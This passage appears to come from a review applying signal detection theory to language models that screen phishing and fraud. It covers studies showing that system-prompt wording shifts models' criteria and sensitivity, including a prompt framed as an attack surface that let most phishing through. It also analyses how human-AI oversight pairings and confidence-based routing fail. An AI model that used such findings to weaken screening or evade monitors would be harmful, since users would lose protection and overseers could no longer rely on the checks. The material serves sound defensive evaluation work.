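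Ganiuly and Smaiyl found an error of only 0.03 in GPT-4's confidence. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Jev had the lowest error of the four systems, at 0.16, so the confidence of each of the three language models was off by more than 16 percentage points on average. The two studies used different messages and also treated the scores differently. Ganiuly and Smaiyl rescaled the model's confidence using labelled emails before they measured the error, while *JEV vs. LLMs* used the models' unadjusted numbers, which are the kind someone gets by asking a chatbot how sure it is.

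Rescaling works only while the mix of messages stays similar. If a score of 90% is perfectly calibrated when half the messages are phishing, the same evidence implies a probability of only about 8% when one message in a hundred is. Good calibration also does not guarantee high sensitivity. A model that gave every message in a balanced test a score of 50% would have no calibration error, but it could not distinguish fraudulent messages from legitimate ones.

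Explanations are harder to check. Eilertsen and colleagues judged the justifications they received to be sensible, but they checked them only informally, and two of the models gave no justification for up to a third of the emails. A sensible explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. For example, a model could cite an urgent tone when its verdict depended on the sender's address.

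Kuikel and colleagues measured this with CC-SHAP. They hid different words of an email and recorded how much each one changed the model's verdict, then did the same for its explanation. The score is close to 1 when the same words influenced the verdict and the explanation in similar proportions.

| Model | CC-SHAP on phishing | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 40% | 100% |
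| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 30% | 100% |
| Wizard 7B | 0.12 | 80% | 95% |

The two models whose explanations best matched their verdicts missed most of the phishing emails, and the most accurate model's explanations matched its verdicts least. These are small, older models, and there were only 20 emails of each kind, so a larger test might reverse the ranking. But an explanation can match a verdict that is wrong, so a reviewer still has to check the address, the link or the supposed sender before relying on the explanation.

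## Experiments that change a model's instructions and keep the messages fixed

Benchmark studies usually differ in model, prompt and messages at once. Giving one model the same messages under several sets of instructions isolates the effect of the instructions. It also tests whether sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are meaningful measures for a language model.

A screener who is told that fraud is common, or that a miss is worse than a false alarm, has a reason to move the cut-off but no new evidence about any particular message. If signal detection theory fits, the cut-off (c) should change and the ability to tell fraudulent messages from genuine ones (d′) should stay the same.

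A language model might not behave this way. It reads the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator writes) and the message as one stretch of text, and computes its verdict from all of it. An instruction could therefore change how suspicious each message looks to the model as well as where the cut-off lies. An operator can avoid this by asking for a numerical score and applying a threshold afterwards, because moving the threshold cannot change how the model ranked the messages.

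If a prompt's wording affects only c, rewriting it trades misses for false alarms, which changing the threshold could do equally well. If the wording affects d′, a better prompt makes the model better at telling fraudulent messages from legitimate ones, and a test with one prompt is a poor guide to how the model will perform with another.

### Six attitudes towards the same emails

PhishNChips, the benchmark behind *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, is the largest experiment of this kind on fraud. Eleven models judged 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails under each of ten system prompts, for a total of 220,000 verdicts. The phishing emails combined real malicious links with text written by a Gemini model. For each email, the model had to either proceed with the link or block it, and blocking counts as flagging the email.

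Six of the prompts gave the model a general attitude. The table shows the average hit and false-alarm rates of the eleven models, with d′ and c calculated from them.

| Gist of the prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the user and err on the side of caution | 93% | 57% | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Tell safe links from phishing | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Decide whether to click (no attitude given) | 57% | 23% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
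| Colleagues routinely share documents | 63% | 32% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Be helpful and avoid blocking honest requests | 60% | 36% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Work quickly and avoid excessive checks | 45% | 26% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The criterion, c, changed by up to 1.2 and sensitivity, d′, by up to 0.8. However, averaging over models with different criteria lowers the calculated d′, as it does with people, and may lower it more for some prompts than for others.

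GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of phishing emails under the cautious prompt and 97% under the prompt that asked for speed. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 83% of legitimate emails under the cautious prompt, for a d′ of at least 1.4 and a c of about −1.6. Under the other five prompts combined, it caught about 20% of phishing emails and flagged about 1.6% of legitimate ones, for a d′ of 1.3 and a c of 1.5. The difference in missed phishing was therefore mostly a change of criterion. The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate for the speed prompt, so whether d′ also fell under that prompt is unknown.

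That prompt told the model that its boss was very busy and valued efficiency. The paper calls such settings adversarially optimised, but elsewhere describes this one as a natural default for a productivity assistant. The second description seems better, and it makes the result more worrying, because someone could write such a prompt without thinking about security.

In a smaller experiment on Gemini 3 Flash, a security-minded system prompt raised the hit rate from 53% to 98.5%. The hit rate fell to 86% when the request attached to each email was security-minded too. The paper omits the false-alarm rates, and hit rates alone can't show whether the drop reflects worse detection or a more sensible criterion for flagging emails.

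### An instruction to check one cue

Three further prompts instructed the models to check whether the link's address belonged to the same domain, or at least the same organisation, as the sender. An email from a bank fails this check if it links to an unrelated website.

These prompts raised d′ and also moved c. During development, Gemini 3 Flash went from catching 60% of phishing with 10% false alarms to catching 88% with 0.7% false alarms. Its d′ rose from 1.5 to 3.6, while its c hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest average hit rate under the general prompts, caught 93.7% with 3.8% false alarms, a d′ of 3.3. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 did slightly better under related prompts, with d′ of about 3.6 and 3.5.

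However, the improvement depended on which emails were tested. In 98.4% of the benchmark's legitimate emails, the sender and the link shared a domain. Much real mail links to a different domain, as when a colleague shares a document or sends an invitation to a video call. When the researcher tested 100 legitimate emails whose sender and link domains differed, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 blocked 89%. Combining GPT-4o-mini's 72% false-alarm rate with its hit rate on the benchmark gives a d′ of only 0.9.

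An ordinary inbox would fall somewhere in between. If a fifth of an organisation's legitimate mail linked to another domain, GPT-4o-mini's false-alarm rate would be about 17% and its d′ about 2.5. With 5.6% of mail malicious, the same model and prompt would have a precision of 25%, compared with 59% at the false-alarm rate measured on the benchmark.

The paper also reports an "instruction specificity paradox", in which narrow instructions made good detectors worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 94.6% of phishing on average under the six general prompts but only 75.4% when told to rely on matching domains. However, its false-alarm rate also fell, from 81.2% to 2.6%. Its sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.7 to 2.6, and its criterion (c) rose from −1.2 to 0.6. On this benchmark, the narrow instruction therefore made Claude Haiku a much better and stricter screener, despite its lower hit rate.

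### When phishing passes the check

Narrow instructions did reduce detection when phishing emails passed the check that the instructions recommended. In 73 of the 1,000 phishing emails, the sender and the link shared a domain, so they passed the check for matching domains. The models' average hit rate on these 73 emails was 81% under the prompt that gave no attitude and 43% under the prompt to rely on matching domains.

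Part of this drop came from a stricter criterion, since the false-alarm rate also fell, from 23% to about 8%. If d′ for these emails had stayed at 1.6, the stricter criterion alone would have left the hit rate at about 59%. The rest of the drop came from a loss of sensitivity, as d′ for these emails fell to 1.2, whereas for all other phishing it rose from 0.9 to 2.4.

Instructing a model to rely on one cue gives that cue more weight and, in practice, gives other evidence less. This improves screening as long as the cue separates fraudulent messages from legitimate ones. When a fraudulent sender satisfies the cue, the model treats a misleading detail as evidence of honesty, and anything odd elsewhere, such as in the request or the rest of the web address, is less likely to change its verdict. The prompt instructed models to decide "primarily" on this check, but many treated it as close to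 decisive.

The models' explanations fit this account. In 281 replies, a model wrongly cleared an email and gave a reason. The paper states that 98% of these replies cited matching domains, although its breakdown puts only 65% in that category. In about a tenth of them, the model mentioned something suspicious but dismissed it because the main check had passed. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused a verdict, especially when the prompt had named the cue. Hit rates on the same emails changed with the instruction, which is better evidence.

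A tenth prompt, meant to fix this weakness, kept the domain check but added that a match does not guarantee safety and that the model could block an email that looked suspicious for other reasons. The table shows results for six models before and after this change. The hit rates are for the 73 emails with matching domains, and the false-alarm rates are for all legitimate mail.

| Model | Hits and false alarms, domain check | d′ | c | Hits and false alarms, with warning | d′ | c |
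|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30%, 3.8% | 1.3 | 1.1 | 77%, 8.2% | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7%, 0.2% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 58%, 2.8% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19%, 1.1% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 85%, 15.9% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66%, 4.6% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 99%, 51.9% | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 78%, 25.1% | 1.4 | −0.1 | 99%, 79.9% | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63%, 2.6% | 2.3 | 0.8 | 96%, 67.6% | 1.3 | −1.1 |

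With the warning, all six models flagged emails more readily, but only the first three also became more sensitive (higher d′). In Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek, the warning changed almost nothing but the criterion, and in Claude Haiku d′ appears to have fallen. With only 73 phishing emails, each hit rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

The fall in Claude Haiku may also be partly an artefact of the formula, which assumes that phishing and legitimate emails vary equally in suspiciousness. If phishing emails varied 1.5 times as much, the rise in false alarms from 2.6% to 67.6% would by itself account for 0.8 of the observed drop of 1.0. The same effect would have shrunk the rises in the first three models, so those are harder to dismiss as artefacts.

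The researcher then retested ten emails that had got past GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 despite the warning. Most got through again, which the researcher takes as evidence of a limit to what prompts can achieve. The retest adds little, because emails chosen for having fooled all three models would be expected to fool them again. A stronger argument for a limit is that the text of an email does not show when someone registered a domain or whether the recipient really knows the sender. However the prompt is worded, the model would need a lookup to get those facts.

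Five of the thirty verdicts changed in the retest, although the main test had used settings intended to make the models' answers repeatable. So an operator can't assume that a model will give the same email the same verdict twice.

### Stated costs and stated base rates

One of the PhishNChips prompts comes close to an experiment on payoffs. It combined the domain check with advice to lean towards blocking, because a missed phishing email is worse than a false alarm. When this prompt replaced the plain domain check, Grok 4.1's c fell from about 0.8 to −0.1 and DeepSeek's from −0.3 to −2.1. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts. But d′ also rose from 2.9 to 3.5 in Grok and fell from 2.0 to 1.6 in DeepSeek. The prompt contained other new wording, including a warning not to trust the email's content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of telling the models that misses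 are worse.

The cleanest test of a stated base rate comes from a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave models student chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries, and told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The study used six base models, which have learned only to continue text, and the assistants their developers made from them by further training. Laubrock calculated d′ from the relative probabilities a model gave to the two answers, so the cut-off did not affect d′.

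Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changed c by an average of 1.19 and d′ by 0.14 over 72 comparisons. In 24 comparisons, c could not change because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. In the other 48, c changed by about 1.8 on average, always towards answering "AI". The changes in d′ went in both directions, but were statistically distinguishable from zero in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where no setting produced nearly uniform answers, c changed reliably every time and d′ in only three.

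These results are good evidence that a language model can have something like a movable criterion, but weaker evidence that d′ would hold steady in a good fraud screener, because the models were poor at the task. Many of their d′ values were near zero. Some were clearly negative, meaning that the models judged human texts to be more AI-like than AI texts, and moving the criterion cannot correct that reversed ranking.

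Raising the share from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 4 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favour, a factor of 16. An ideal observer would therefore shift its log odds by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models shifted by 6% to 51% of this amount, while five of the six assistants shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. In one assistant, naming the human share first instead of the AI share nearly halved the shift, from 10.65 to 5.61.

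These assistants moved their criterion too far, whereas people usually move it too little. Suppose a mail screener reacted the same way when told that 1% of messages are fraudulent. Compared with an even split, the odds of fraud should fall by a factor of 99. A model that shifted three times as far on the logarithmic scale would act as though about one message in a million were fraudulent, and would flag almost nothing. Operators would do better to calculate the adjustment for a low base rate themselves and apply it to the model's scores.

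Laubrock's results also show that a low d′ does not necessarily mean a model cannot tell AI texts from human ones. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the two well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages and 2.66 for the newspaper passages, even where the models' answers were near chance. Showing the models 16 labelled examples also raised d′ in many cases. The d′ of a model's answers therefore depends on how it is questioned, and a different method may reveal more of what it can distinguish.

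### Refusing requests and judging honesty

Refusing unsafe requests resembles fraud screening because the model must stop harmful items without stopping harmless ones. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) counted a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. They tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. The prompts fell into eight families, including instructions to answer directly, to refuse unsafe requests and to ask for clarification. Each family had vague versions, explicit versions, and explicit versions with added instructions for doubtful cases.

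Prompt family explained more of the variation in c than in d′. Its partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after the other factors' effects are removed, was 0.29 for c and 0.08 for d′. For prompt explicitness, the values were 0.19 for c and 0.01 for d′. More explicit prompts made models more likely to refuse but not reliably better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

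These shares depend as much on how consistent an effect is across models as on its size. The largest average difference between two families was about 0.25 in c and about 0.21 in d′. The change in c was more consistent, since all 13 models refused more readily under prompts to refuse than under prompts to answer, while d′ rose in some models and fell in others. Averaging over many models could therefore suggest that prompts hardly affect sensitivity, even if they produce a real gain or loss in a particular product.

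The analysis counts a reply as a failure to refuse if the model asks a question or offers a safe alternative, even when the model has recognised that the request is dangerous. Prompts that encourage clarification can therefore lower the measured d′ without making the model worse at recognising danger. The classification of the replies is also uncertain, because another language model did the labelling and a human checker agreed with its final labels on 69% of 105 replies from the newest models.

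Ten of the models answered 850 requests. The three strongest, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 each, and the set that all 13 models shared contained eight unsafe requests, so the results for these three show little about how steady their d′ is. When Gupta and Tanwisuth left out these three models, prompts still affected c much more consistently than d′.

In lie detection, the setting can determine a model's criterion almost by itself. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash and varied the setting, the share of lies and the persona given to the model. In one study, MSUToday (2025) reports, the model was right about 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths, which indicates a strong bias towards answering "lie" (c of about −1) and little ability to tell lies from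 truths (d′ of 0.2). When the statements were about friends, the same model leaned towards believing people.

Changes in instructions may affect larger models less. In the experiments by Velutharambath and colleagues, step-by-step instructions reversed the truth bias only in smaller models, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B showed it under every prompt. The larger models were more consistent but not noticeably more accurate, so consistency across prompts does not indicate that a model's verdicts are correct.

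### Temperature, steering and the preference for "No"

Operators can also change a model's behaviour without rewriting its prompt by adjusting its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. At zero the model always chooses the most probable word, and higher values make less probable words more likely to be chosen. Cacioli tested whether temperature works like a criterion, using 168,000 answers that three small models gave to factual questions at seven temperatures.

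Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 made the criterion less liberal, but it also raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) by 0.07 to 0.15. In this experiment, the "signal" was a correct answer, and the evidence was the probability the model gave to its own answer. Changing the temperature changed the answers themselves, so the model was no longer judging the same items. Its probabilities became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell, in one case from 59% to 34%.

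Temperature should affect both d′ and c, even when a fraud classifier gives one-word answers about the same messages. Choosing the word by chance is equivalent to adding random noise to the model's evidence before it applies its cut-off. Suppose the model's log odds of fraud have a standard deviation of 2 within each kind of message, with d′ = 2 and c = 0.5 at temperature zero. At a temperature of 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, which raises the total standard deviation to about 2.7 and lowers d′ to about 1.5 and c to about 0.4. A higher temperature has no obvious benefit for a simple verdict.

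Cacioli also gave two of the models a prompt asking for caution. It moved c by no more than 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Asking small models to be cautious may therefore make them slightly worse at the task.

Whether a criterion is a lasting trait of a model is a separate question. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. They used a fixed rule to calculate how much the tool would help or harm, so all models faced the same scale of evidence.

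Most of the models whose criterion the researchers could measure well were conservative, answering "Yes" less often than the rule warranted. When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, they found that four of 16 models mainly preferred the word "No", so their conservative answers had little to do with caution. The same problem could arise in fraud screening. A model that prefers "No" may look conservative when asked "Is this message fraudulent?" and liberal when asked "Is this message safe?", even if its assessment of the message is the same. Asking both questions would reveal this.

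Sensitivity on these questions agreed with sensitivity on three of four other tests of when to act. The criterion on these questions had almost no correlation with the criterion on three of the four tests, so a model that is cautious about using tools may still open links too readily.

Dong and colleagues could nevertheless move the criterion deliberately. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that was associated with answering "Yes" and added to it while the model ran, a technique called steering. They then trained four models to imitate their own steered versions. On six further benchmarks, all four trained models became more likely to act, while the AUC, where the researchers could calculate it, stayed within 0.02 of its previous value. Of these experiments, this one came closest to moving c alone.

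Accuracy then rose by up to six percentage points in models that had been too cautious, and mostly fell in models that had been too ready to act. Steering five models towards action lowered accuracy in 12 of 25 cases. When the researchers instead used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering, accuracy fell in only one case. Adding a constant, chosen in the same way, to the score for one answer did as well in 19 of the 20 cases where it was possible. An operator with access to a fraud classifier's scores can therefore probably set its criterion without steering, using a modest number of labelled messages.

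### What an error rate describes

PhishNChips is the only one of these experiments that varied the instructions on fraudulent messages. The results on stated base rates, refusals, lies, temperature and steering come from other judgement tasks, so applying them to fraud is an inference. No experiment gave a model the share of its mail that was phishing and then measured both kinds of error. This would be easy to do with a current model by stating shares of 1%, 5% and 50% for the same emails and recording a suspicion score for each.

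The evidence from fraud shows that a model's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on the prompt, the threshold and the messages it screens. GPT-4o-mini caught 94% of phishing with one prompt on one set of emails, but with the same prompt it caught 30% of the phishing whose sender and link matched. The direct question about suspicion in the Heiding studies and the rule that turned a rating of 50 into a flag are also part of the screener being measured.

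A prompt that works well with one model can fail with another. With the warning that a matching domain does not guarantee safety, false-alarm rates ranged from 2.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79.9% for DeepSeek. A new version of the same model may also behave differently. Dong and colleagues found that two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria on opposite sides of neutral. If a provider replaces the model behind a mail filter, the operator's old error rates may no longer apply, even if the prompt is unchanged.

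Translating the messages while keeping everything else the same can also change a model's error rate. When Hasan and colleagues translated their emails, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate rose only from 10% in English to between 13% and 14% in the other languages, while Grok-3's rose from 24% to between 41% and 45%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate of the three in English, but its rate in Bangla was 30.6%, more than twice GPT-4o's. An organisation mainly concerned about false alarms would therefore have chosen the wrong model for its Bangla-speaking staff if it had relied on the English results. The test included only nine phishing emails in each language, too few to tell whether the models had become worse at distinguishing phishing from legitimate emails or merely more likely to flag any email.

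Trusting a monitor therefore requires testing its model and prompt together on messages like those it will receive, and testing again whenever the model, the prompt or the mail changes. The test set should include legitimate messages that break the pattern the prompt relies on and fraudulent ones that fit it. In PhishNChips, those two groups made up only 1.6% of the legitimate emails and 7.3% of the phishing emails, so failures on either group barely affected the overall scores.

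## The mathematics of combining a human and a machine judgement

Pairing a person with a language model improves screening only under three conditions. The two must misjudge different messages, there must be a rule for identifying whose verdict to use when they disagree, and the rule's benefit must outweigh the extra time and new mistakes it introduces.

The average accuracies of a person and a model do not determine how much combining their judgements can help. Suppose a model judges 90 of 100 messages correctly and a person judges 80 correctly. If the person also misjudges all ten messages that the model gets wrong, the person can never correct the model, and even always choosing the correct verdict when they disagree gives 90 right answers. If they never misjudge the same message, choosing this way gives 100.

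Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define opportunity as the share of items on which the person is right and the model wrong, and risk as the share on which the model is right and the person wrong. The person's accuracy minus the model's equals opportunity minus risk, so the difference between the two shares can be calculated from average scores, but the size of each share cannot. A perfect chooser, which always picks the correct judgement when person and model disagree, would beat the more accurate of the two by the smaller share.

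Shi and colleagues compared committees of three people with Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 items from the oversight of AI systems, such as factual claims, deceptive replies and unsafe plans. The committees were right on 62.5% of the items and the model on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of the items (the opportunity), and only the model was right on 15.5% (the risk), so always choosing the correct judgement when the two differed would have given 78.0% accuracy. With the same accuracies and independent errors, the opportunity would have been 21.7%. Shared errors therefore reduced the opportunity by about two-fifths.

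### Rules for two verdicts

The simplest rules use only the two yes/no verdicts. Take a person who catches 75% of fraud and flags 11% of legitimate mail, like the participants in the NEST-Phish study, and an invented model that catches 90% and flags 4%. If their errors are independent, a rule that flags a message when either of them flags it misses only what both miss:

hit rate = 1 − 0.25 × 0.10 = 97.5%

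false-alarm rate = 1 − 0.89 × 0.96 = 14.6%

A rule that requires both to flag the message multiplies the rates instead:

hit rate = 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5%

false-alarm rate = 0.11 × 0.04 = 0.4%

The table also gives d′ and the precision when 5.6% of mail is malicious. The last two rows are based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the person's evidence and the model's among messages of the same kind.

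| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 75% | 11% | 1.9 | 29% |
| Model alone | 90% | 4% | 3.0 | 57% |
| Either flags, independent | 97.5% | 14.6% | 3.0 | 28% |
| Both flag, independent | 67.5% | 0.4% | 3.1 | 90% |
| Either flags, correlated | 94.1% | 13.3% | 2.7 | 30% |
| Both flag, correlated | 70.9% | 1.7% | 2.7 | 71% |

Even when the human's and the model's errors are independent, these rules mainly shift the threshold for flagging a message. If the operator lowered the model's threshold until it flagged 14.6% of legitimate mail, the model would catch 97.6% of fraud without any human work. When the human's and the model's evidence is correlated, both rules separate fraud from legitimate mail less well than the model does alone.

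### Reviewing only what the model flags

Many organisations would apply the stricter rule by having someone check the model's flags. Among 10,000 messages, 560 of them fraudulent, the invented model flags 504 of the fraudulent messages and 378 of the honest ones. At the NEST-Phish participants' pace of 23 seconds per email, checking these 882 messages takes between five and six hours. The reviewer clears 336 of the honest messages, but also 126 of the fraudulent ones.

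The reviewer never sees the 56 frauds the model missed and wrongly clears another 126 that it flagged, so total misses rise from 56 to 182. Even ignoring the reviewer's time, the check is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than about 2.7 false alarms, which is unlikely for fraud. Reading the 9,118 messages the model did not flag would recover 42 of the 56 frauds it missed, but it would take 58 hours and add about 1,000 false alarms.

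In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms where an automated monitor raises an alarm and a human operator examines the data and confirms or rejects it. They modelled the two as partially correlated noisy channels and found that the pair's performance depends heavily on how the alarm's threshold interacts with the operator's strategy. They showed that the best threshold for the pair is different from the one that works best for the monitor alone, which designers usually choose, and that taking the operator's workload into account could bring large gains.

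In the invented example, a reviewer who catches 75% of fraud limits the pair to 75%, whatever the model's threshold. A reviewer who confirms alarms more readily might catch 95% of fraud with 40% false alarms. If the operator also lowers the model's threshold until it flags 10% of legitimate mail, the pair catches 91.2% of fraud with 4.0% false alarms, provided their errors are independent. That is slightly better than the model alone at the same false-alarm rate, but the reviewer has to check about 1,480 messages instead of 882.

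A person can also read every message while seeing the model's verdict. The best strategy is then to apply a loose criterion for fraud to messages the model flagged and a strict one to those it passed. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology paper, gives the resulting hit and false-alarm rates. The overall hit rate is the average of the person's hit rates under the two criteria, weighted by how often the model flags and passes fraudulent messages. The overall false-alarm rate is calculated the same way from legitimate messages.

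If fraudulent and honest messages are equally common, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best strategy for the person and model above catches 93.6% of fraudulent messages and wrongly flags 4.6% of honest ones. Its d′ of 3.2 is only slightly higher than the model's 3.0, even though the person reads every message.

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) calculates the most a person and a binary aid could gain by working together. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, the pair can reach only 2.06. These limits assume that the two have independent evidence and that the person gives the aid's verdict the right weight. Trusting the aid too much moves the pair's performance towards that of the aid alone, and trusting it too little moves it towards that of the person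 alone. When one of the two is much weaker, a modest error in trust can make the pair perform worse than the better one would alone. People commonly shift their criterion less than they should in response to the aid.

### Weighting two scores

Combining two graded scores can be more accurate than combining two yes/no verdicts, because a verdict leaves out how strong the evidence was. *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group* (Sorkin and Dai, 1994) derives a group's highest possible detection performance from its members' sensitivities. The derivation below is for two screeners whose scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 within each kind of message.

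Let the scores have sensitivities d₁ and d₂, and let ρ be their correlation among fraudulent messages and, separately, among legitimate ones. A weighted sum with weights w₁ and w₂ has a sensitivity of

d′ = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂)

The numerator is the distance between the average sums for the two kinds of message, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the sum. The best weights are proportional to d₁ − ρd₂ and d₂ − ρd₁. Substituting them gives

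d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

The table applies this to a model with a d′ of 3.0 and a person with a d′ of 1.5, and compares it with plain averaging, which weights both scores equally. The last column shows two screeners that each have a d′ of 3.0.

| ρ | 3.0 and 1.5, best weights | 3.0 and 1.5, plain average | 3.0 and 3.0, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.35 | 3.18 | 4.24 |
| 0.25 | 3.10 | 2.85 | 3.79 |
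| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 3.46 |
| 0.8 | 3.35 | 2.37 | 3.16 |

If the two scores are independent, combining them raises sensitivity from 3.0 to 3.35, which increases the share of fraud caught from 75% to 85% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the correlation between the scores, ρ, is 0.5, the gain is zero because the best weight for the person's score is 1.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 0. The weaker screener adds nothing whenever ρ equals the ratio of its sensitivity to the stronger screener's. Plain averaging does worse than the model alone once ρ exceeds 0.125, so someone who doesn't know the correlation could easily make screening worse by weighting both opinions equally.

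The recovery at ρ = 0.8 occurs because the best weight for the person's score is negative. At a given model score, more suspicion from the person therefore counts as evidence that the message is genuine. The person and the model are misled by largely the same features, so the person's score serves mainly to estimate their shared error and subtract it. This is unlikely to work in practice. If ρ were really 0.5, the same weights would lower d′ to 2.6.

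The correlation ρ must also be estimated separately for fraudulent and legitimate messages. If two screeners have sensitivities of 3.0 and 1.5 and their scores are uncorrelated within each kind, the scores will still have a correlation of about 0.5 across a balanced collection, because both screeners score fraud higher. An analyst who used that figure in the formula would wrongly conclude that the person adds nothing.

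### Routing by uncertainty

A system can let the model decide clear cases and pass the rest to a person, instead of combining two judgements on every message. *JEV vs. LLMs* proposes, but does not test, a related cascade in which a fast decision model handles routine mail and a language model reviews uncertain cases or writes explanations for analysts.

The trade-off between a model's errors and the cases it declines to decide was studied before language models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits Chow with formalising it, and Geifman and El-Yaniv with studying it for deep neural networks. Two numbers describe the trade-off. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

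With a neutral criterion, the earlier model with a d′ of 3.0 errs on 6.7% of messages. If it refers to a person every message whose score lies within half a standard deviation of its cut-off, it decides 86% of messages itself (its coverage) and errs on 2.6% of those (its selective risk). The table shows what happens when a person with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral criterion decides the remaining 14%.

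| Situation | Model right on passed-on messages | Person right on them | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | – | – | 6.7% |
| Useful confidence, independent evidence | 68% | 77% | 5.4% |
| Useful confidence, ρ = 0.5 | 68% | 53% | 8.7% |
| Useless confidence, independent evidence | 93% | 77% | 8.9% |

Routing messages to a person helps only if the person is more accurate than the model on those messages. When the two rely on some of the same evidence, messages that are hard for the model also tend to be hard for the person, and the person's accuracy on them falls from 77% to little better than guessing. If the model's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the person receives a random sample, most of which the model would have classified correctly. The person's accuracy across all messages is therefore the wrong figure for planning such a system.

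A confidence score is useful for routing only if it is lower for errors than for correct answers, which calibration does not guarantee. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the expected calibration error of four models' stated confidence fell from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032 after adjustment on separate data. The adjustment, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the accuracy observed at about that level and never reverses the order of two scores. An operator can use it to learn how often answers with a score of 90% are correct, but it cannot move a confident error into the group that a person will see.

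In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for Gemini's stated confidence and 0.64 for the level of agreement within a human committee. They tested several rules for choosing between the human and the model answer, including taking the more confident one and using the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, adjustment and pairing, the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. That figure overstates how well the rules perform, because Shi and colleagues picked the best one after seeing the test results.

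Asking a model several times and treating inconsistent answers as a sign of uncertainty has a similar weakness. Qwen 2.5 72B wrongly labelled 43 phishing emails as valid in the original and all six reworded versions that Toth and colleagues tested. A system that sent only inconsistent cases for human review would have let all 43 through. Supplying the sender, links and attachments more than halved that number, so better evidence helped more here than asking the same model again would have.

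A more ambitious method, learning to defer, trains the routing rule on how well the human and the model each perform. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with introducing it as a choice, for each case, between the model's prediction and a human expert's. One common version keeps the model fixed and learns only the rule for passing cases to the expert. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes that simple rules based on the model's score can fail here when experts are specialised or the data change. For example, an accountant may recognise a fraudulent invoice but not a fake notice from the IT department, and the model's uncertainty about a message is the same whoever receives it.

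Training data for a rule that predicts whether the person or the model will be right is hard to get, because both must have judged each message and its true status must have been independently verified. An organisation that already sends reviewers only the unclear messages has no human verdicts on the clear ones, so it would have to send reviewers some of those too.

### Measured error correlations

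The clearest measurement of how far people and models make the same errors in detecting fakes comes from a study of photographs. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 genuine images of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged parcels and receipts. Each of six image generators then produced an imitation of every image. The 136 lay participants judged 20 images each, and four models judged all 1,400.

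People classified about 64.8% of the images correctly, with similar error rates on genuine and synthetic images. The models never called a genuine image synthetic, but on average they detected only 44% of the synthetic ones. Tan and colleagues also measured how strongly correct answers correlated between each pair of judges across 999 images. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models.

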